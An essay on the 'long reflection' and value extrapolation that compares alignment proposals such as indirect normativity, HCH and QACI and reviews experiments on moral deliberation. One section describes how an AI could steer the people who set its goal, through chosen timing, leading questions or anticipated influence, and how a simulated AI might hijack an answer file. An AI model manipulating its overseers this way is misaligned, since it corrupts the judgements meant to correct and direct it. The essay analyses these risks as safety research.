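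In a later essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether one of Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing AI also applies to humans. Yudkowsky argues that events do not correct bad goals as they correct bad predictions, so a mind that resolves its inner conflicts could end up wanting almost anything. Carlsmith points out that human minds are also full of inner conflicts, and that events do no more to correct their goals than they would an AI's. If there is no objective moral truth, he writes, ethical reflection is "substantially a free for all". People might still converge because they have similar brains and upbringings, but he calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

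He also shows how absurd this fear becomes when taken to an extreme. Someone who thinks that any small change in values would ruin the future cannot trust other people with it, or even themselves next week, after they have read another book or fallen in love. They would have to become dictator at once. Carlsmith rejects this view, and he thinks many humans with vast power would make a far better world than a paperclip maximiser would. His example also limits how far Armstrong's argument can be taken, because someone who refuses every change in their values cannot correct the mistakes they started with.

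### The order in which people learn things

People have worried since at least 2008 that reflection may not lead a person to any particular set of values. That year, during a series of posts in which Yudkowsky set out his theory of morality, a commenter named Marcello objected that small accidents could make extrapolation incoherent. A person's mood when they first hear an argument could affect whether they trust it, and that would affect how they respond to later arguments. Carlsmith sees the same influence of accidents in ordinary lives. In one example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and moves to Delaware with her for her medical training. They are soon reading Seneca and spending their evenings with libertarians.

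An ideal deliberator would face this problem on a larger scale. Nobody can take in all human knowledge at once, so somebody has to choose what the deliberator learns and when. The deliberator might care more about other people after reading a hundred stories about kindness than after reading a hundred about cruelty. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asked in 2026 whether one should begin with world history, Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy or the LessWrong forum. Whichever came first would change how the reader understood the rest. The commenter doubted that a perfect memory and a billion IQ points would let someone give every idea a fair chance, or that anyone knows what a fair chance would be.

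Yudkowsky replies that under CEV the AI acts only on the coherent parts of an extrapolation and otherwise keeps options open. This addresses the danger that an AI will enforce whichever outcome it reaches first, but the AI may have very little to do if not much is coherent. The reply is also harder to apply to a long reflection that people live through. An AI can run an extrapolation many times in different orders and check which conclusions stay the same, but a civilisation can't do this because it considers ideas in only one order.

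Another defender of CEV accepts that the result will depend partly on luck. He imagines 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano living together in comfort until a large majority of them agree on a plan. Slightly different starting conditions might lead to a quite different plan, but he would be happy with one picked at random, since almost any would be much better than a universe of paperclips. Picking at random is reasonable if most of the possible plans are good. It does not help if nearly all the copies would accept some persuasive but bad idea, whatever order they think in. Some outcomes might be the same every time because the copies always accept such an idea.

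Natural selection favoured moral feelings that helped human ancestors leave descendants, and would have done so whether or not those feelings matched any moral truth. Philosophers who make "evolutionary debunking" arguments infer from this that moral intuitions are poor evidence of what is right. The underlying biology is well supported, so a thoughtful deliberator would almost certainly encounter such an argument. Which values they gave up would depend largely on which intuitions they applied it to. A utilitarian might use it to dismiss people's special concern for their own children while still believing that pleasure is good. An egoist could use it against altruism, and someone who applied it to all their intuitions might have no values left.

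Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) describes an episode of this kind in his own life. When he was young, he thought he had a duty to follow an objective morality from outside humanity if he ever found one, and he questioned everything else, including altruism and the value of happiness. He later decided that no such morality existed, and that this was no reason to throw out human values. He recovered them gradually, and for some time the idea that people could simply live and have fun seemed too good to be true. An AI that took instructions from him in those years might have ended up with a much bleaker idea of the good than one that waited, even though he could have given it sincere reasons for those instructions.

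A commenter on Dai's essay argued that tribes that agreed on rules such as not killing their own members outlasted tribes that did not, and that philosophers later tried to fit theories to those rules. In the commenter's view, the theories were only ever rough summaries, so nobody should be alarmed that they all have serious problems. The commenter took evolution as a reason to worry less about moral philosophy, whereas the young Yudkowsky responded to much the same history by being ready to give up his attachment to happiness.

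*The Meaning of Right* also tries to keep values fixed while people change. Yudkowsky says killing would still be wrong if somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people. By "right" he means a particular standard, which covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy and much else, and not "whatever my future self wants". The standard also includes arguments that would persuade him if he heard them. This rules out the pill, but the implications are less clear for Carlsmith's egoist novel, which changes people by persuading them. And if the order of the arguments affects which ones persuade him, "the arguments that would persuade me" does not define a single standard.

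A comment under *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. After a century of computing, someone has found only 2 and 7. A friend gives them another factor, which they can check by dividing. Then the friend hypnotizes them, and they wake up certain that the answer is 2 × 2. Similarly, people who reflect using the best method they know can still miss something crucial, and they also need to tell helpful information from harmful.

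Another participant answered that the number has the same factors however anyone finds them. If there is no moral truth apart from what people would endorse, then whatever the process they endorse produces is their goal, and there is no further truth for them to miss.

This answer works well for the few people who have one definite process in mind and would accept whatever it produced. The same participant admitted not knowing which process they would endorse, and said that choosing one felt partly like trying to discover who they were. If choosing is an attempt at discovery, it can presumably fail. It also matters how sure people are of their values to begin with. Somebody who has no idea what makes a future good may lose little by deferring to a process whose result they cannot predict. But an altruist who defers to such a process and becomes an egoist loses something she cares about now,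 even if there is no moral fact for her to get wrong.

### Faults that more time does not remove

Wei Dai attributes the problem to human abilities and motives. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which Ord replied to, he lists eight flaws that he chose because they look hard to fix even with AI help or greater human intelligence.

Several of Dai's points concern competence. People have no workable moral framework, since consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all face serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-term planning, and they do not realise how bad. Dai's examples are FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder said he was making money to do good, and the early years of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. People also do not understand what philosophy is, which makes it hard to know how to get better at it. Because they underestimate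 the whole problem, they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obey humans or making sure the right people build it first.

The remaining flaws have more to do with motivation. Dai says that morality is in practice a kind of status game, and that careful philosophy earns no status in most places. Much of what people want is power or rank, which one person can gain only if another loses, yet they rarely mention this when they discuss how to improve the long-term future. They are also easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship, infatuation, spirituality and plausible-sounding philosophy. For the last of these, Dai cites Objectivism, Ayn Rand's defence of self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. People can also lead themselves astray in these ways.

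If Dai is right, people could spend a thousand years of debate competing for status and falling for bad philosophy. In his exchange with Ord, he also warned that humanity might end the process too soon out of collective overconfidence. He thinks this is one reason humanity cannot make itself safe first and reflect afterwards, since reflection is itself dangerous until people have corrected most of these flaws. Ord was sympathetic but not fully convinced, and said he was not sure how to give "humans are bad at philosophy" a definite meaning.

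Other readers disputed particular items. One thought that FTX showed fraud and bad incentives more than philosophical overconfidence, and another said its founder would have been fine if he had followed ordinary moral rules. A further objection was that the status game may be useful, because status motivates many people to do anything at all, and a society that ranked philosophers highest might not get much done. Dai's diagnosis does not depend on every item, but this last objection is awkward for him. If people tried to correct a flaw that also served a useful purpose, they could make themselves worse, and by his own account they would be overconfident while doing it.

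Dai still wants humanity to take a long time. He notes that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long period. If they preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, the improvements may build on one another until people are fit to reshape the universe. He says this may not succeed.

The word "mysteriously" matters because people who do not know why they improved cannot be sure which conditions to preserve. One commenter credits a large network of people with different blind spots who point out one another's errors. If so, that variety needs protecting, and a small group of deliberators would be a poor substitute. Another commenter thinks that people mostly became better at looking moral. Cameras made bad behaviour riskier for public figures, and machines made it easier to do without slaves,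 while most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but keep paying for it. If so, good behaviour depends on who is watching and how much people must give up to behave well, and it could be lost during a long reflection if either changed.

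## The case for short stages, resets and supervised copies

Several AI researchers have looked for a way to keep the benefits of long reflection without letting it change the people who have to judge the result. They separate the total amount of thinking from the time any one mind spends on it. A thousand years of work could come from one person working for a thousand years, or from 365,000 copies of that person who each work for a day and leave notes for the next. With copies, nobody has more than a day to change from the person everyone agreed to trust at the start.

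Because these researchers mostly wanted a goal to give to a powerful AI, most of their designs rely on hypothetical reflection.

### One person with all the time they want

An early design, from Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), has no stages or resets. It gives an AI a precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Christiano knew of no earlier goal that met this standard, though he did not think his own adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. His motive, given in a short summary called *Formalizing value extrapolation*, was that people living under the threat of catastrophe should concentrate on staying alive and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone on a more relaxed schedule.

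That someone is a simulated person. A mathematical object, H, describes a particular human brain, and another, T, describes the person's surroundings, which include a computer of unlimited power. The person thinks for as long as they like and then outputs a number between 0 and 1. The AI's only goal is to make that number high. The person can use the computer to simulate the AI and watch what it does, so the number can serve as a score for the AI's behaviour. No real AI could run this simulation in full, but it could still work out that almost anyone in that position would give a very low score to an AI that tortured people.

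One reader asked, in effect, how the person would stay sane. He imagined somebody kidnapping Christiano and shutting him in a box for life with a single moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years Christiano might well be mentally ill, and he might give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment could distract him or change his values, and if the simulation ended as soon as he answered, he might think mostly about dying. Christiano replied that somebody with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making themselves an extremely pleasant place to work. He said they could then make a community to work with, out of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

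This answer depends heavily on the first few weeks. The person has to design a world and choose its inhabitants before there is anyone to consult, and another reader thought that keeping one's own values steady while doing this was far too hard for one person. Early choices would also shape later ones. Someone might start by making an attractive companion and end up putting off the question forever. Christiano himself pointed out that a person who noticed they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If people's real values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to benefit themselves at the expense of the living humans who built it.

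*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post on the design, objects that technical details like these settle moral questions without anyone noticing. For example, hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulated brain, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about suffering. The running time is another such detail. Christiano has replaced the question of what is right, which people have argued about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, and nobody has reliable intuitions about that.

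Nobody checks the final number either, because that number is by definition the AI's goal. If the person goes wrong in year 300, the AI will still pursue whatever they believe in year 1,000.

### Small steps that approve one another

Christiano later described a more cautious way of idealising somebody, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay about idealised values. The person takes "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next" instead of jumping straight to an ideal self. The first steps fix whatever is most obviously wrong with the person's situation, such as the threat of extinction or a destructive conflict with other people. Each step leaves the person better placed to choose the next.

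Carlsmith agreed that it seemed reasonable to trust such a process more than one's present self. But Christiano himself thought the method would quickly become less useful once people had fixed the obvious problems, because they would then face hard questions about which kinds of improvement were best. Even the simple steps involve value judgements. A person has conflicting desires, and an improvement that looks neutral may strengthen one at the expense of another, much as an early reform can change who holds power in a group. Approval at every step also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as Armstrong's seven selves show.

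Christiano has also sketched a version for real people, in which the steps last about an hour. An AI keeps the people safe while they deliberate however they like. After each hour, somebody estimates what percentage of the person's value was lost through the changes they underwent. Much later, when the humans understand far more than the AI did at the beginning, they give it a mark for what it achieved. The AI's score is that mark multiplied by each of the hourly shares of value that survived. If a robot impostor replaced the person during one of those hours, the score would fall to almost nothing, and good hours afterwards could not raise it again.

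Multiplication also turns small hourly losses into large ones. Suppose a person loses one thousandth of 1 per cent of what they value each hour. They have 92 per cent left after a year, but only about 1 per cent after fifty years. To keep 99 per cent for fifty years, they would have to hold the average loss to about one part in 44 million an hour. Nobody can notice so small a change in themselves. People would presumably report no loss, so the score would reveal the impostor but not the slow drift. Christiano said he saw a lot of problems with this way of combining losses but still expected something like it to work.

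### Many copies with a short job each

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* divides the work of answering a question among copies of a person, Hugh. Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had such a machine. Giving the machine part of his question is like giving that part to another Hugh, who has his own machine and can pass on smaller parts in the same way. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the process.

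Suppose the question is whether fish can suffer. Hugh might ask one copy what kinds of nerves fish have, a second what behaviour would count as evidence of pain, and a third whether he has left out anything important. Each copy starts fresh, knows only what its question contains, and sends back only an answer. The Hugh who asked then judges the answers, and he can ask further copies to look for mistakes in them. If every Hugh consults ten others, and there are five layers below the first, 111,111 Hughs take part. Together they do nearly 13 years of round-the-clock thinking, though each thinks for only an hour.

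Christiano called HCH the best precise model he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also a pretty problematic one. Other researchers have argued about whether many people thinking briefly can replace one person thinking for a long time. In one example, a business owner would need to study the relevant law for a year to write a good contract. The hope is that an enormous team of copies of the untrained owner could do as well together. One sceptic saw no reason at all to expect HCH to do anything remotely like what a person does by thinking for a long time. A defender answered that it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert, even if HCH doesn't match what a person does by thinking for a long time.

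The defender's standard makes sense for contracts, because people can find out whether a contract holds up. It is much harder to say what an expert on one's own values would be, or how Hugh would recognise the work of a team that had gained such expertise.

### The same day, over and over

Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"). *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of posts on the proposal, presents it partly as a way to implement the long reflection and CEV. The method is to take one real stretch of time, usually a day, and work out what would have happened if it had begun with a different message.

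On the real day, a program generates a gigabyte of random data and shows it to the user, whom Leake calls Cindy. She thinks for a day and sends back a file. The random data serves only as a label that lets the AI pick out this one event from everything else in the universe. The AI starts pursuing its goal only afterwards, and that goal depends on what Cindy would have answered if she had been shown something other than the random data. Cindy knows the whole plan beforehand.

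In the first link of the chain, Cindy opens the file that morning and finds, in place of the random data, a short question about what the AI's utility function should be, meaning the formula the AI uses to score possible outcomes. She realises that she is in one of the hypothetical days and can't settle the matter by evening. She writes down her first ideas and instructs the AI to use whatever she would have answered if the file had contained these notes.

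The second link starts on the same morning. Cindy has the same memories and mood as before, and doesn't remember the first link. The file now contains notes in her own style. She reads them, perhaps finds a mistake, makes a little progress, and ends with the same instruction.

A third Cindy opens the longer notes. She can pass them on again, or she can write an agreed phrase to show that she is finished, followed by a formula for the AI. She can also ask for fifty separate chains to work on the problem from different starting points, and one more to compare what they find. Even after a thousand years' worth of days, the last of her successors will be only a day older than the real Cindy was when she sat down.

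The notes may become the difficulty. A gigabyte holds about a billion letters, and someone reading at an ordinary speed for 16 hours would get through less than 0.2 per cent of it. Later Cindys would have to rely on earlier ones' summaries, or on their software, since Leake also lets them write programs and pass them on. Whoever wrote the first page that each Cindy reads would greatly influence the rest.

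The risk of an accident also grows with the length of the chain. One reader imagined a Cindy, millions of links in, who is hit by a truck while out for a walk, and another who drops a coffee cup on her keyboard and types a nonsensical command that the AI then obeys. Leake proposes giving 1,000 slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 Cindys, then discarding garbled or missing answers before passing anything on. Leake and Persson have since written out the proposal in mathematical form. Much of their work concerns how to locate Cindy's file among all possible universes and swap its contents without disturbing anything else.

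### Sending explorers ahead

In Carlsmith's imaginary civilisation of ghostly copies, when one copy wants to try something that could lead it astray, such as altering its own mind, many others watch, help and question it. A reader of the essay turned this safeguard into a procedure.

A supervisor copy asks many explorer copies to enter a secure room, then locks it. The explorers pursue a line of thought that might be dangerous and write down their conclusion. Each explorer must then say, while taking a lie-detector test, that they did not come across a harmful idea. The supervisor reads the conclusion only if every explorer passes; otherwise, nobody outside the room ever sees it. This would all happen inside one simulation, where the explorers would live very well even if they never again affected anything outside it.

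The supervisor therefore decides whether to read a message before reading it. Hugh and Cindy don't do this in the basic versions of HCH and QACI. She doesn't need a reset because she never sees the bad idea. However, a lie detector only catches people who say what they don't believe, so Carlsmith's altruist would pass even after the novel had made her an egoist. It would be better to ask her whether she cares less about strangers than she did when she entered the room, since she might honestly say yes. But the supervisor has to think of the right question in advance, without knowing what the explorers will find.

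Requiring every explorer to pass the test helps if only some copies would be persuaded by a harmful idea. If 30 per cent of copies would recognise the idea as harmful, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten explorers will report it. But if each explorer also has a 5 per cent chance of failing the test after a sound line of thought, the rule will suppress 40 per cent of the good conclusions. Both figures assume that the explorers react independently, which they probably won't, because they are copies of one person and have spent weeks together in a locked room.

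### What a reset leaves in place

A reset restores the deliberator's mind but leaves the message unchanged. If one Cindy writes down a harmful idea, the next Cindy reads it with a fresh mind and no warning.

Dai made this point in an exchange with a defender of Christiano's approach. To show that a positive argument for safety was at least possible, the defender imagined a person called Som who works for an hour on a single page of text. The defender argued that hardly any naturally occurring page would corrupt Som's values in that time. If a Som with sound values also writes only harmless pages, the next Som's values will stay sound too, and so on along the chain.

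Dai found three gaps in this. First, someone without a brilliant mind might still write a corrupting page, using a model of Som and some fairly crude search methods. Second, Som might corrupt himself. The short-lived Soms have to send one another information to do work that would take one person days or years, and one of them could pass on a mistaken philosophical epiphany. Third, the system's output affects what people ask it next, so later pages do not turn up naturally. Someone could submit a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to assemble a corrupting page.

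The defender had no good answer and found the last objection especially interesting. Dai thought nobody could make rigorous claims about such systems without deeply understanding how philosophical reasoning works, and was not optimistic that anyone would reach that understanding in time.

A small risk at each handover adds up over many handovers. If the chance that a handover passes on something corrupting is p, the chance that this happens at least once in n handovers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1 per cent, the chance over 1,000 handovers is 63 per cent. At one handover a day, Cindy would reach 1,000 in less than three years.

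| Handovers | Total risk if each carries 0.1% | Total risk if each carries 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 365,000 (a thousand years of days) | practically certain | 31% |

Nobody knows the value of p. The calculation also assumes that the handovers are independent and that corruption, once in the notes, stays there. If each new Cindy instead had a 1 per cent chance of spotting and removing the corruption, then with p at 0.1 per cent the notes would be corrupt about 9 per cent of the time in the long run. That is much better than near certainty, but still worrying for a process that decides an AI's goal.

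Resets protect against ideas that are only sometimes persuasive. A bad idea has to persuade a continuous thinker only once, but with resets it has to persuade a fresh Cindy every morning. If it works on 90 per cent of fresh Cindys, it has a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 links. If it works on 99.9 per cent of them, the chance is 98 per cent. Resets therefore remove weak ideas and keep the ones that would persuade almost anybody in Cindy's position, which will include traps as well as true ideas. They also remove good ideas that are hard to explain.

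Asking many copies at once has a similar effect. A majority vote among 101 copies will almost never adopt an idea that persuades 30 per cent of copies, but will adopt one that persuades 60 per cent about 98 per cent of the time. Dai allowed that averaging over many runs would cancel out an error that arose by pure chance, but averaging can't help if Som is naturally prone to a particular mistake, or becomes prone to one from being in such a strange situation. Leake concedes that weird ideas could take over the network of Cindys, and answers only that this seems unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

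### How much to let through

A designer could make the messages so short that they have little room for anything harmful. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guide to Christiano's plan for training AIs along the lines of HCH, reports his guess that a copy is probably safe if it can only ever receive one of 10^8 possible inputs, and probably unsafe if it can receive one of 10^30. In ordinary English, those correspond to messages of about 10 and 38 words.

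Putting the line there makes some sense, because somebody could in principle test all 10^8 messages in advance. At an hour each, that would take about 11,400 copies working non-stop for a year, and nobody could do the same for 10^30. Cindy's gigabyte is far outside the range, with about 300 million times as many bits as a message chosen from 10^8 possibilities. The comparison is a little unfair to Leake, because a limit on the whole set of inputs also has to cover messages from an enemy. Cindy's notes come from earlier Cindys who mean well, though they may still be wrong.

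Ten words are too few to convey much moral philosophy. The copies in Christiano's version can get round this limit by passing material to one another without looking at it. For instance, one copy could ask others to check the steps of a long argument and receive only their brief verdicts. The copies are then less likely to be seduced by the argument, since none of them takes in the whole of it. But some good arguments about what matters may only persuade someone who understands them in full.

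### What resets throw away

Dai raised a related objection to a scheme of Christiano's built from imitations of a person who works for short periods. An argument changes a person's mind partly in ways they can't put into words. If every ten minutes, or every day, they lose everything they can't write down, they may never reach the conclusions they would have reached by continuing to think.

Fred, who stopped hating Steve only as he grew, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the process reset him every evening and left him a note saying that, after some years, he would no longer hate anybody. He might believe the note, but he would still hate Steve every morning. He would have to decide whether to act on a report about feelings he did not have, much like ordinary Joe when galaxy Joe tells him about the mirrored machines.

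Resets also make trust harder to build. People who work together for years learn who exaggerates and who admits mistakes, and they know how they learned it, but a fresh copy has only the notes, including the notes about which other notes to trust. No copy will become more patient or less vain through long practice. The Cindys also share the blind spots Cindy had that morning, so they can't correct one another as a varied group might. Leake's proposal allows for longer intervals and several different people, but each extension makes it less simple.

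If the AI simulates the copies in detail, every reset may end somebody's life. One reader suggested saving the copies on disk so that they could live in the good future they had helped to bring about. Leake thought that either this or recomputing them later would work, and said that, as the user, Leake would consider those local deaths a small sacrifice for a better chance of saving the world. Another user might disagree.

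Christiano thought a safe AI only had to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflected however they preferred. It did not have to reproduce what someone would conclude after years of reflection. For example, he was happy to trust his future self, even if that future self used a toaster whose design he had never studied, or learned relativity from a textbook somebody else wrote. These things would slightly change the course of his thinking, but he didn't regard that as a disaster.

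Dai replied that people have a lot of experience with toasters and textbooks, and know that a textbook by another human is unlikely to derail someone's thinking beyond recovery. Nobody has comparable experience with long chains of brief imitations. Short trials might not supply it either, since the scheme copies people's short-term behavior and discards the internal changes that could matter most over a long time. Dai's argument is stronger for moral questions than for the business owner's contract, because no court can test a moral conclusion.

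### Whether the AI could steer its own judges

If an AI gets its goal from people's answers, it has an interest in what they answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways a capable AI could influence those answers. Without saying anything false, it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or especially alert, phrase questions ambiguously, or ask leading questions.

Simulated deliberators seem safer here, because the AI cannot speak to them. Leake also relies on Cindy's real day ending before the AI starts pursuing its goal, so the AI can't have altered the person whose answers it is trying to predict. It has no reason to predict her wrongly either, since its goal is what she would really have said.

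A reader of Christiano's summary thought that the AI might influence the simulated person anyway. The person might try to predict how the AI would behave under each goal they could give it, and choose accordingly. An AI that understood this could settle on behavior that made an easy goal look best, and so influence the person without any contact. The reader suggested that this might be a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

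Another participant answered that this works only if the person listens, so the simulation should take no input from the AI, and the people inside should not run a copy of it, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. The objector accepted this. But Christiano expected the simulated people to let the AI in eventually, once they were capable enough, because they would need to study it to control it. The isolation therefore protects them only early in the reflection, and they have to judge for themselves when they no longer need it.

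Another reader imagined that, many links into Cindy's chain, somebody in the simulated world builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It realises it is in a simulation, takes over the answer file and tells the outer AI to make as many paperclips as possible. Leake could only hope that this never happens during a simulated day, and doubted that having 1,000 Cindys check one another would stop it.

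Real people who deliberate under an AI's protection lack even the early isolation. Christiano hopes that any tampering serious enough to corrupt their final verdict would show up in the hourly check as a loss of nearly everything they valued. The check works only if the people doing it, with whatever help they have, understand what is going on as well as the AI does. Christiano regards achieving that understanding as the core of the safety problem and spends nearly all his time on it.

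## Whether longer deliberation improves moral judgement

Researchers have given ordinary people and professional philosophers more time to think about moral and political questions, more arguments to consider, or other people to think with, and have measured what changed. The time spent thinking ranged from two minutes to a working life. Nobody has held a long reflection, or run the thought experiment in which Cindy lives the same day a thousand times. The researchers had no known correct answers to check people's judgements against, so they measured other things, and the value of each result depends partly on what they measured.

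### Two minutes

In an experiment published in 2012, the psychologists Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether thinking time makes people more responsive to good arguments. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, which people tend to keep condemning even after hearing reasons not to. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the pair did nothing wrong. Some answered straight away, and others had two minutes to think first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had the two minutes. This result is encouraging for those who trust reflection, but the sample was small. Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, a Czech paper on the same question, gives it as 142 people from a Harvard study pool.

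The effect did not show up in larger samples. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the thinking time made any difference. Among 717, the strong argument did slightly better, whether or not students had the two minutes to think.

Paxton and his colleagues also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, accepting harm to one person for a better overall result, after working through short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce the paper's findings. In the more recent attempt, from 2023, the maths problems did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

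A newer experiment suggests that reflection may push people the other way. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Even if both results were solid, we would need to know whether utilitarians or rule-followers were right before calling either change an improvement.

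Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried four ways of making people think harder: making them wait, offering them money, asking them for reasons, and priming them to think analytically. The cases came from the philosophy of knowledge and language, not ethics. In one kind, people judged whether someone knows something if they have good grounds for believing it but are right only by luck. None of the four methods changed people's answers.

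Some philosophers object that these short experiments don't test what they mean by reflection. Antti Kauppinen wants a Socratic conversation in which somebody varies the example and draws out what each answer implies. Kneer and his co-authors reply that philosophers' own verdicts on such cases seldom come from a process this thorough, and that critics can't settle the matter by defining reflection so that no experiment could count against it. That is a fair reply in a dispute about philosophical method, but defenders of a long reflection have always had in mind something closer to Kauppinen's conversation, lasting for years. The experiments mainly count against the idea that people already have better answers and only need to slow down to find them.

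### An hour in class

An hour of teaching seems to have a larger effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read one article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity, according to UC Riverside (2020).

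The researchers also looked at what the students bought. Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* notes that earlier evidence on ethics teaching came mostly from contrived laboratory tests and people's reports of their own behaviour. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports early figures from a 2019 conference, in which the share of meal-plan spending that went on meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. The researchers saw no sign of a rebound in the two months for which they had data.

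In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students in three classes read and discussed the philosopher James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism, and half of them also watched a video promoting vegetarianism. According to Faunalytics' summary, the students came to think worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food, and changed what they bought in the dining halls.

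These results are the best evidence in this literature that moral argument can change what people do, but they are weaker evidence that it improves people's values. The follow-up lesson presented only one side, so it was closer to persuasion than to deliberation. Nobody gave a matching group an equally good defence of eating meat. If such a defence had raised meat sales by as much as the actual lesson lowered them, the students would have resembled the readers in Carlsmith's example, who become egoists because they happened to pick up a particular novel.

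### A weekend

The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberative polls, in which a random sample of voters answers a survey, spends a few days discussing the issues, and answers the survey again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from all over the United States stayed at a hotel in Dallas from Thursday to Sunday. They talked in groups of about 13, read briefings that gave both sides of each proposal, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Another 844 people answered the same surveys without attending.

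The organisers tried to prevent the pressures that can push an unmoderated group to extremes. Moderators had to keep their opinions to themselves, the groups took no votes and did not have to agree, and participants gave their final answers in private.

Many participants changed their minds. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition to it rose from 58 to 75 per cent. Republican support for protecting people whose parents had brought them into the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. The two parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. The gap grew slightly on some others, such as a Green New Deal and more drilling for oil and gas. The views of the people at home hardly changed.

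Discussion appears to have been essential. In earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an extrapolation should let people grow up together. It is less encouraging for a design in which one person deliberates alone using a file of notes, although that person might find notes from an earlier copy of themselves more persuasive than a briefing paper.

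In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, ten months later, the scores had moved most of the way back, and compared with the control group the effects "appear to wash out". According to PolicyEd, participants had also mostly returned to their old feelings about the other party after a year.

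The participants' interest in politics lasted better. They followed the presidential campaign more closely than the control group did, were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress. Shortly before the election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this gap to a "civic awakening" that began in Dallas. Their analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both people's engagement and their vote, which is hard to be sure of.

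The reversion doesn't much trouble Fishkin and his co-authors. They want to know what the public would think while the issues were fresh and people had really engaged with both sides, and for that purpose Sunday's answers are the right ones. Afterwards, people forget the arguments and go back to their usual friends and news. This view is reasonable if Sunday's opinions were better than July's. But the mood at the hotel may have influenced people in much the same way as the campaign later did, and we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right. Either way, an AI told to act on these voters' considered views would get different instructions depending on whether it asked them in September or the following July.

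More follow-ups are coming. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes a similar event in July 2024 for more than 400 young people, with two later surveys to see which effects last.

### A career

Moral philosophers have spent far longer on moral questions than laboratory volunteers have. If long practice helps, their judgements should depend less on accidents such as which case they read first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as other people. In a second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tried to remove this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields.

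Each participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, somebody can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, somebody can stop it by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Some participants read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a lever drops the victim onto the track. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Among participants who read Switch and Push, 24 per cent rated the two the same if they read Switch first, compared with 45 per cent if they read Push first.

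The wording of a choice mattered even more. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 per cent did when they were described in terms of lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

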